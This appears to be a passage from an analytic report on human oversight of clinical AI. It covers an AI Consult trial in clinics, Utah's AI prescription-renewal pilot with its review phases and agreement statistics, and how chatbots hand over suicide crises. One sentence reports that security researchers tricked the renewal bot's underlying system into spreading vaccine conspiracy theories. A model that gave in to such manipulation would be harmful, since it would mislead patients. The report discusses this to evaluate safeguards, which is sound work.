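Both panels judged care from written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the rollout, the typical clinical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A clinician who examined a child's chest properly but didn't record it may get a poor score, and a prompt to record the examination would raise the score without changing the care. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where this effect is most likely.

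Korom and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. When they had OpenAI's models rate the visits, GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that the difference might reflect Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it, since clinicians had been writing for a similar model. They also point out that the models agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with one another. That supports using the models to rate records but does not show that the records reflect the care.

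Clinicians with AI Consult prescribed fewer wrong medicines, which is stronger evidence that care improved, because a prescription is part of the treatment as well as an entry in the notes. But the trial found no clear change in several specific decisions. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% without it. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed a real improvement, but there is no sign of a large one.

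Patients' reports also cannot establish whether care improved. In the rollout, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Some patients evidently want a prescription, so a tool that prevents unnecessary antibiotic use could disappoint them even if it improves their care.

### Errors that stay green

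The colours are a useful but rough guide to errors in treatment and diagnosis, and no guide to errors in tests. In the rollout, raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, 54% of those with yellow and 34% of those with green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46%, 35% and 21%. For tests, raters found errors in about 30% of visits at every level.

Physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, so some of the errors in green visits may be differences of opinion. Even so, a green tick is weak evidence that the treatment is right. Penda added it because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, but they may also take it as approval. Njeri values hearing that she is "doing okay". A neutral sign that the check had finished would end the wait without that reassurance.

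Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout. Korom and colleagues found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. In three, AI Consult had failed to suggest a safer course. These involved a child's misdiagnosed stomach ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and a clinician who missed a positive test for a stomach infection. In three others, the software could not have helped because the clinician had not recorded the necessary information or the patient had left before care was complete.

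Two patients died, and AI Consult had produced red alerts in both cases. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group that could not see alerts. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom AI Consult recommended giving oxygen. The infant's case occurred early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

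Requiring clinicians to acknowledge a red alert makes it harder to miss, but the design has no fallback if they then do nothing. At Kaiser, a remote nurse keeps checking the chart after an alert. Penda could similarly send unresolved red alerts to a senior clinician, but it has about 1,000 visits a day, and even at the improved rate of 20% of visits with unresolved red alerts, that would mean about 200 calls a day. Penda would have to reserve the calls for a few signs of immediate danger, such as low oxygen in an infant.

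## Utah's AI prescription renewals

In Utah's pilot, software decides whether to renew a patient's prescription and a physician checks the decision, whereas at Penda's clinics the clinician makes each decision and the software comments on it. If the software proves safe, Utah plans to reduce the checking in stages, from every renewal to a small sample. This would gradually move the pilot from general review to targeted intervention, but after seven months it was still in its first stage.

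### What the state allowed

The software belongs to Doctronic, a company with a free health chatbot and a network of physicians who offer video visits for $39. Utah normally reserves prescription renewals for licensed professionals. In October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend rules to test AI, signed a 12-month contract with the company (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The state's licensing division promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or to discipline physicians for allowing their names to be used on renewals that the software authorises, but patients can still sue.

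The waiver covers only state rules. Federal law also does not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot had begun in December and that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal. The software can renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. The medicines include contraceptives and drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software cannot start a new drug, change a dose, or renew injectables or controlled substances. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

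### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label, matches the name and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician.

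Next, the software interviews the patient with questions modeled on a physician's. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that were due. It then applies clinical guidelines to decide whether to renew the prescription.

A case can reach a physician in three ways:

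- The software escalates it automatically if it is too complex, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests that the medicine may be causing harm.
- The patient asks for a physician, at any point and without having to give a reason.
- The pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued the renewal, sends it to a Doctronic physician.

The pharmacist's power would matter most in the later phases, when no physician would see most renewals before the patient took the medicine. But the agreement does not require Doctronic to send the pharmacist the interview, so a pharmacist is better placed to notice a dangerous combination of drugs than a symptom that the patient mentioned only to the software.

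The fallback for a technical failure is weaker. If the software cannot match the patient to the bottle, it gives them an email address for technical support instead of calling a clinician. In the Swedish mammography trial, by contrast, a software failure brought in a second radiologist.

Withholding a renewal can also be unsafe, because the patient may run out of tablets. Utah's pharmacists can often prevent this. They may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine already on file without the prescriber's approval, according to a memorandum on health records from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026).

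### Three phases of review

The original agreement reduces physicians' involvement as follows:

| | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | First 250 | Next 1,000 | All later patients |
| What brings in the clinician | Every renewal | Every renewal, and any escalation | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals, and any escalation |
| What the clinician receives | The AI's decision and the history it took | The same | The same |
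| Who answers | A licensed physician | A licensed physician | A licensed physician |
| How fast | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | After the pharmacy receives it | At the monthly review; no fixed limit for escalations |
| If nobody answers | The pharmacy receives nothing | The patient may already be taking the medicine | The same, for a renewal that the software approved |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases. But the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase, and the state repeated this requirement in April.

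The state has since changed the condition for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups are the classes in the drug list, of which there are at least nine, phase one will cover at least 2,250 prescriptions. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly allergy tablets and statins could have ended advance review for blood thinners.

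Even so, by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. A further 1,000 without one would lower the limit to roughly 0.2%. The agreement also bases the length of each phase on the number of patients rather than on time, so a popular service could pass through both phases before a slow harm appeared. For example, a medicine may damage a patient's kidneys long after the physician has approved the renewal.

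The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold. The office therefore has to decide, after seeing the results, what rate of physician agreement with the AI is good enough.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for instance because the patient needed new lab tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

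For every 100 requests, this works out as:

| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72) | 65.5 | 6.5, where the physician wanted more information |
| AI escalated the case (28) | 19.3 | 8.7, where the physician saw no need to escalate |

If all 6.5 of those renewals should have gone to a physician, about 26 cases per 100 needed one. The software escalated 19 of the 26, a sensitivity of roughly three quarters. It also needlessly escalated about 9 of the other 74, which gives a specificity of 88%.

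Some reports say that physicians agreed with the AI 97% of the time. This higher figure counts a recommendation as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and, Fierce Healthcare reports, usually thought the renewal was fine. Out of every 100 recommendations, the second physician therefore accepted about six of the nine that the first had objected to.

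This figure is legitimate, but it favours the AI because the second opinion could overturn an objection but not an approval. If second physicians had also read the approved renewals and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 83% of recommendations. The 91% is the better measure of how often one physician accepts the AI's recommendation. On the more generous measure, only about two renewals per 100 requests needed a physician but were not escalated, and the software's sensitivity rises to 90%.

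The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That could mean the AI is about as good as a physician. It also means that physicians disagree fairly often about what a safe renewal requires, so agreement with any one of them is only a rough test of the AI.

### What agreement with a physician can show

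A physician who asks for more information, such as a recent blood test, may then renew the medicine unchanged, so the request alone does not show harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update written about three months into the pilot, says that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between the AI and its physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Because physicians were approving every renewal, this evidence is about the AI and its reviewers together and does not show what would have happened without the reviewers.

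The sample was small. If it contained 200 requests, for example, the 95% confidence interval around the 91% agreement rate would run from about 85% to 95%. The reviewers were also Doctronic's physicians, so the company has a stake in both sides of the comparison. The state has since started an independent review.

The physicians also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they could easily miss it too. The pilot is using general review to decide whether general review is still necessary, but reviewers overlooked many errors in the experiments with flawed AI output, and every error the pilot's physicians missed made the AI look better. If Doctronic's physicians had noticed only a third of the unsuitable recommendations, as in the Biro simulation, the true number would have been about 19 per 100 requests instead of 6.5, and the software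 would have escalated only half of the cases that needed a physician. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because these physicians knew they were testing the software.

A hospital or state could reduce this problem by having some physicians interview patients without seeing the AI's decision. It could also plant a few unsuitable renewals among the real recommendations to see how many the reviewers catch.

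The results suggest that targeted intervention would reduce physicians' work to about a third of cases. Out of every 100 requests, they would handle the 28 escalations and a sample of roughly four to seven renewals. Doctronic hopes to reduce that share further. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could respond to the overly cautious escalations by tuning the system to approve more renewals.

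Tuning the software to reduce needless escalations could make it less safe. If tuning removed half of them but also two of the 19 appropriate escalations, physicians would have about six fewer cases per 100 requests, but sensitivity would fall from 75% to 67%. According to the state's data sheet, caution is welcome in a new system and the office is in no hurry to reduce it.

### The licensing board's objections

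On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned about it only after it went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, since the prescriber may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

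The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It also lists the questions the AI must ask about side effects, interactions and effectiveness.

The physician's approval is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but only for phase one. The board's concern about renewals without clinical judgment applies mainly to phases two and three, when that approval would no longer be required. The American College of Physicians made the objection more precise in a letter urging board members to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe, effective and equitable. On that view, the pilot could continue in phase one and produce some of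 the evidence.

The law professor Michelle Mello raised a different concern. Physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of her commentary. An AI that renews blood-pressure tablets correctly every time could still cause a patient to miss a cancer screening, and the pilot's agreement rates would not count that as an error. The limit on consecutive renewals reduces this risk if it brings patients in as often as their own physicians would have.

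Making renewals difficult also causes harm. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. If the pilot helps such patients, the 8.7 needless escalations per 100 requests burden them as well as physicians. But after three months, the state had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as availability at night and in several languages.

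Patients can also defeat a trigger that relies on their answers. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers tricked the system behind the renewal bot into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories. Responding to the findings of an outside security test, the state said the pilot's safeguards greatly limit the danger to typical users and prevent the dispensing of controlled substances. A more ordinary risk is that a patient who wants a quick renewal will leave out a side effect that might get them referred to a physician.

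### Access to health records

A patient's health record could reveal some of these omissions. Surescripts can show that a patient has been collecting a blood-pressure drug, but not that their kidneys have deteriorated or that a hospital told them to stop taking the drug. In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the state considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the health record before renewing a prescription.

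It set out three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the record or the patient agreed to a free video visit. Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these, but a patient could decline both after giving a reason. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

The office recommended Option B. It argued that many prescribers already work without the full record, including emergency departments, telehealth companies and physicians who approve renewals in bulk for absent colleagues. A strict requirement would also exclude people with no usual doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate and may benefit most from the service.

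The comparison with other prescribers is weaker than it looks, as the memorandum partly concedes. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The record is also most useful in long-term treatment, which Doctronic's software handles. The case for Option B relied partly on a physician approving every renewal, which will end after phase one. The office could accept Option B for now and require the record, or a video visit, before a group of medicines leaves phase one.

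The memorandum proposes laboratory test requirements for several drugs on the list, although it also argues that the list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, current laboratory results would have to be on file before each release. The software would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke-like bleed in the brain, interacting medicines and planned operations, and any positive answer would send the case to a physician. The patient would also have to see a physician at about 90 days, followed by a physician's review twice a year.

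These are better triggers than the original agreement's reference to clinical complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds". A pharmacist or auditor can easily check whether a blood test is on file, but not whether software has judged complexity correctly. The memorandum also proposed similar rules for steroids and a diuretic, and suggested removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. The state has since removed flecainide and the headache medicine butalbital from the list.

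The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. Doctronic had by then taken out malpractice insurance for the AI, even though its terms denied liability for malpractice. The state now says that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but that physician may have approved only the protocol, not the individual renewal.

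### What prescribers say they would accept

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 American clinicians with authority to prescribe. Few supported AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off, even for the kind of task that Utah chose:

| | Support for patients without complex conditions | Support for medically complex patients |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals of low-risk drugs | 23.5% | 14% |
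| Renewals of high-risk drugs | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescriptions, at any risk level | 5% or less | 5% or less |

In the survey, 67.4% of respondents said they would not permit AI prescribing without an escalation mechanism. The mechanism described in the question halts the AI and calls a clinician when the AI's calibrated confidence falls below a set level. The Utah agreement requires escalation for complexity and conflicting information but does not require calibrated confidence.

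The same respondents mostly opposed AI prescribing in the table above, so the result does not mean that two thirds would accept it with such a mechanism. They seem to regard good escalation as necessary but not sufficient. They also thought a badly calibrated mechanism would make the AI less safe than no escalation at all. Perhaps they feared false reassurance, although software that occasionally calls a physician should still catch some errors that software without escalation would miss.

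LaRocco and colleagues also asked what a clinician should receive after an escalation. 71.0% of respondents wanted a summary of the competing options when the evidence supported several treatments. That fell to 36.9% when the AI had seen too few similar patients, and 46.9% preferred the clinical data with no recommendation. The preference for data alone is consistent with the experiments in which wrong advice misled doctors, though the respiratory study found that withholding advice can also leave patients untreated.

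Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to be mainly responsible for setting the confidence threshold. This matters for Doctronic's tuning plans because a company that sells renewals has a commercial reason to prefer fewer escalations. The state says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less, but a company that escalates less needs less of its physicians' time.

The survey has clear limits. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues think people with negative views may have been more likely to answer. The clinicians also gave opinions about hypothetical systems and had not compared the AI's renewals with those that busy practices approve every day.

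### The pilot in late 2026

Seven months after the January announcement, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. Until then, a physician had approved every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so there were no results from renewals issued without prior review. The 12-month term ended in October. In its FAQ, which by then also covered newer pilots, the state treated any extension as a separate decision and did not announce one.

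Utah has nevertheless expanded the wider programme. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the state announced three more clinical pilots on 5 October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises, and Nolla Health will diagnose acne and prescribe creams for it. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators, which addresses one of the main criticisms of Doctronic's pilot.

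The rules for Nolla correct several weaknesses in Doctronic's original agreement. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases and never miss a rule that should have stopped it. Doctronic's agreement rate would be below that threshold at 91% but above it at 97%, depending on how second opinions are counted, so a state that sets a threshold also has to specify how it will count them.

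Nolla's rules also bring back general review after a severe adverse event. The company must report the event within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses autonomous prescribing, and physicians must again approve every prescription. Doctronic's original agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time but has no automatic return to general review.

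## Chatbots that must hand over in a crisis

In Utah, the software can supply medicine only through a physician or a pharmacist. But a person who tells a chatbot late at night that they are thinking of suicide may be alone, with no clinician ready to take over. The chatbot has to recognise the danger from text and then persuade the person to accept help from somebody else. Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, had both an automatic crisis trigger and staff who read every message.

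### Therabot's crisis pathway

Therabot is a language model trained on expert-curated therapy conversations. Separate software classifies the risk in what users write. In a podcast interview with Hepburn, *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, lead developer Nicholas Jacobson explains that the software distinguishes a clear intention to die soon from thoughts of death with no intention of acting on them, which are common among psychiatric patients. It also checks for self-harm, aggression, and dangerous drug use or eating behaviour.

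Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes what happens when the software detects high risk. A button flashes on the screen, and the user can tap it to call 911 (the American emergency number), call 988 (the national suicide and crisis line) or text a counsellor at Crisis Text Line. The system also pages the research team, and a member calls or texts the user to assess the danger and arrange further care if necessary.

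Therabot's chat stays open even if the user ignores the button and does not answer the team's call. Jacobson argues that someone who refuses every other kind of help may still talk to Therabot, so he would rather not take it away. That is reasonable if its replies in a crisis are safe, but if they are not, the design has no safe state to fall back on. Grow Therapy's software instead pauses the conversation, and it can also notify the client's own therapist. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), almost 75% of Therabot's users in the trial were receiving no other treatment, so most had no therapist to notify.

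During the trial, staff also read everything that users and Therabot wrote in near real time, whether or not the risk software had flagged it. They saw each reply after the user had received it and had to contact the user separately to correct it, whereas the physicians who watched AMIE's chats live could speak to the patient at once.

### The trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) recruited 210 American adults through online advertisements. Participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could continue unprompted for another four.

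After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2. A fall of five points counts as clinically meaningful. Hepburn gives the improvement in depression as about 51%, but people on the waiting list also improved, so roughly two fifths of it would probably have happened anyway. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, and both differences were large by the usual rule of thumb.

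National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, points out that participants knew which group they were in, some were also having other treatment, and most were well educated. People also contacted users when something went wrong during the trial, so the results do not show how Therabot would perform unsupervised.

### What the crisis trigger could not catch

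Staff stepped in 28 times. They acted on safety concerns 15 times and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times.

A crisis trigger detects signs of danger in what the user writes. It is not designed to detect when the chatbot has given medical advice to a calm user. Without staff reading the messages, the trigger would probably have missed all 13 cases that needed correction, or 46% of the interventions.

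The software may also have missed some of the 15 safety concerns. Neither Hepburn nor the National Elf Service reports how many it had flagged before a reader noticed. Because staff read everything, the trial was a rare chance to measure a crisis trigger's sensitivity directly. The figure matters because Jacobson says the software has worked "exceptionally well" and plans to rely on it more in later trials.

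Reading every conversation is practical only on a small scale. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total. At 15 seconds for each message and its reply, reading them would take 115 hours, or about four hours per intervention. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Jacobson monitored all the messages himself.

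With 100,000 similar users, the reading would take about 1,900 hours a day. Acting only on safety concerns would be far more manageable. If concerns arose at the trial's rate over eight weeks, the service would handle about 250 contacts a day, though it would still need staff at night. Software could take over some of the corrections. A program like AMIE's guardrail agent could check each reply for medical advice before the user saw it, without a human reader.

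### How often chatbots recognise an emergency

General-purpose chatbots usually have no clinical team behind them, so there may be nobody to catch an emergency they miss. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. In 64 of the 960 responses, the right advice was to go to an emergency department immediately. In 33 of those 64 (52%), ChatGPT Health instead recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

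That figure comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a further test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool missed none in 128 responses.

The miss rate also depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergency cases to six other models. With the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, the models missed 17% of emergencies. When they answered patient-style messages in their own words, they missed 50%. But in every one of those free-text misses, the model advised same-day care, which the graders had counted as the 24-to-48-hour option. Many answers also asked the patient to check something first, as a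 chatbot can in a real conversation. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' results on suicide are harder to attribute to the answer format. ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner that links to 988, but the banner appeared for only four of 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts. In one case, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of that case, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results, which do not make suicide less likely.

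A larger psychiatric test, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), found fewer misses. Using 112 written cases, it found that the chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They had often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly, but gave a less urgent answer because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. Their stated confidence was high in all 23 misses, so a handover trigger based on low confidence would have caught none of them.

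The same chatbots escalated many cases needlessly. Of their 786 errors at all levels of urgency, 763 were too cautious. The test was also easier than a real conversation, because each message contained all the relevant facts and the chatbot had instructions to assess urgency. People in distress may reveal the important facts slowly or not at all.

Newer models still miss physical emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 study, tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave insufficiently urgent advice in 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each figure comes from only 50 responses.

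A chatbot can also recognise distress and still fail to hand over. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* relays a TIME report on a test by the company Scale AI. The company ran 25 models through 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In about 35% of the conversations, the model recognised the distress but offered no crisis line or other useful resource. Results were worse in long conversations.

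Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, warn that an app built on a company's model may lack the safeguards the company adds to its own chatbot. A good result for that chatbot may therefore not carry over to the app, so regulators would need to test the app itself.

### Who can take over

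A chatbot can pass a crisis to four kinds of receiver, which need different things to work:

| | Hotline | Named contact | On-call clinician | Emergency services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The user's country | Not needed to send an alert | Needed if the clinician has to send help | The exact address |
| Consent | The user decides whether to call | The user enrols and the contact accepts | The user agrees to monitoring and calls | The user decides, if the chatbot only gives the number |
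| Staffing at night | The hotline provides it | The contact may be asleep | The service must pay for it | Already in place |
| What the receiver learns | What the caller says | That there is a concern | The conversation, if staff can read it | What the caller says |

Even the simplest handover, showing a phone number, often goes wrong. Scienceline describes a 2025 study by Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues, who tested 29 chatbots with messages about suicide. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country. Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk* reports that only slightly more than half gave the right number even after the researchers entered a country.

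A newer option is to alert someone the user has named in advance. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver. The nominee has a week to accept, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT introduces a trusted contact feature for users at risk of self-harm*. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert the contact and encourages them to reach out to that person first. A trained team then reviews the conversation and decides whether to send the alert. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour and does not send the contact a transcript, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

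An hour may be too long if someone has already taken an overdose, and OpenAI does not present the feature as an emergency service. The feature also protects only people who enrol. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend before her death. People who hide such thoughts may never nominate a contact unless they do so while they are well.

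An on-call clinician can judge the danger and keep trying to reach a user who does not reply, but has to deal with false alarms. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants set off an automated alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required contacting the user.

A cautious trigger can be expected to send needless alerts. Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* describes a team that treated a missed crisis as 20 times worse than a false alarm. Under that weighting, the software should flag any message with more than about a 5% chance of coming from someone in crisis.

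### Whether people accept the help

People often do not call a helpline when a chatbot tells them to. Wysa's *AI detects 82% of mental health app users in crisis*, the company's own account of its therapy app, reports that only 2.4% of users in a confirmed crisis chose to call one, although the app encouraged them repeatedly. The 82% in the title leaves out any crisis that the software missed and the user did not report, so it does not measure the software's sensitivity.

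Better detection achieves little when few of the people detected call a helpline. If a chatbot detects 82% of 1,000 people in crisis and 2.4% of those detected call, about 20 people call. Perfect detection would raise that to 24, whereas persuading 10% of those detected to call would raise it to 82 at the same detection rate. Some of the others may recover with the app's safety plan or call later, so immediate calls may understate the benefit.

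Persuading people to contact a helpline is difficult, however. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, studied visitors to the Dutch helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to make contact. They randomly assigned 1,222 visitors to receive either a message that addressed their reason for not calling or general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33% used a direct link to the helpline after the tailored message and 36% after the general one, a difference that could be due to chance. If nobody who dropped out used the link, about 22% of all participants did.

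That is still much better than usual for the website, where fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Showing people the link directly may have helped, though the trial did not test this and its participants had volunteered for research. A click also does not show that anyone spoke to a counsellor.

In the Dutch trial, the most common reason for not calling was that people thought their problems were not serious enough. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, the most common reason was a belief that crisis lines would not help, and some participants wanted to avoid the police. Callers who do reach a counsellor may then be referred to other services. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* cites an older American study in which counsellors referred 654 callers to health care and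 42% followed through.

When a clinician calls the user, the user does not have to make contact first. Therabot's team did this, but users could still decline to answer.

### What the law requires

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing, humanlike conversations with their users. Crisis protocols are a common theme of these laws, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws of California, New York and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws differ in which products they cover and what they require, so a general assistant or a therapy app may face a duty in one state and not in another. Lowenstein Sandler expects no federal law to harmonise them (*Navigating The Emerging Patchwork Of State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

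The common duty is to refer the user to help, which is much less than Therabot's team did. Lowenstein Sandler's lawyers advise companies to use trigger words and provide a path to a telephone number. But a company that shows a hotline number only for a short list of words could miss many people in danger. When Hepburn typed that she felt overwhelmed and had thoughts of "not wanting to be here", the companion app Character.AI did not show its help button, although Therabot's crisis software had responded to the same language. Character.AI seemed to react only to particular words such as "suicide".

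Lawsuits may push companies to offer more than a hotline number. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that families in four states settled five cases in January 2026 over teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. The families had alleged that the chatbots lacked clinical escalation protocols and did not notify parents when minors spoke of harming themselves. A settlement does not establish a legal duty to take either measure, but it gives companies a financial reason to consider doing more.

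### The objection to human readers

Some people confide in a chatbot because they believe no person will find out. In the Dutch trial, 11% gave fear of being found out as their reason for avoiding the helpline, even though it is anonymous. If such people learn that staff read their chats, they may stop mentioning suicide, and then neither the software nor the staff can detect the danger.

Therabot's participants had agreed to let Jacobson read their messages and still wrote 260 each on average. Jacobson says they felt they could let their guard down. This shows that some people will talk openly under supervision, but people who objected to being supervised would not have joined the trial.

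A service could limit the intrusion on users' privacy by letting staff read only flagged conversations and a random sample, provided users know this before they start. With enough users, the sample would show how often the chatbot goes wrong, but most people who received inappropriate replies would get no correction.
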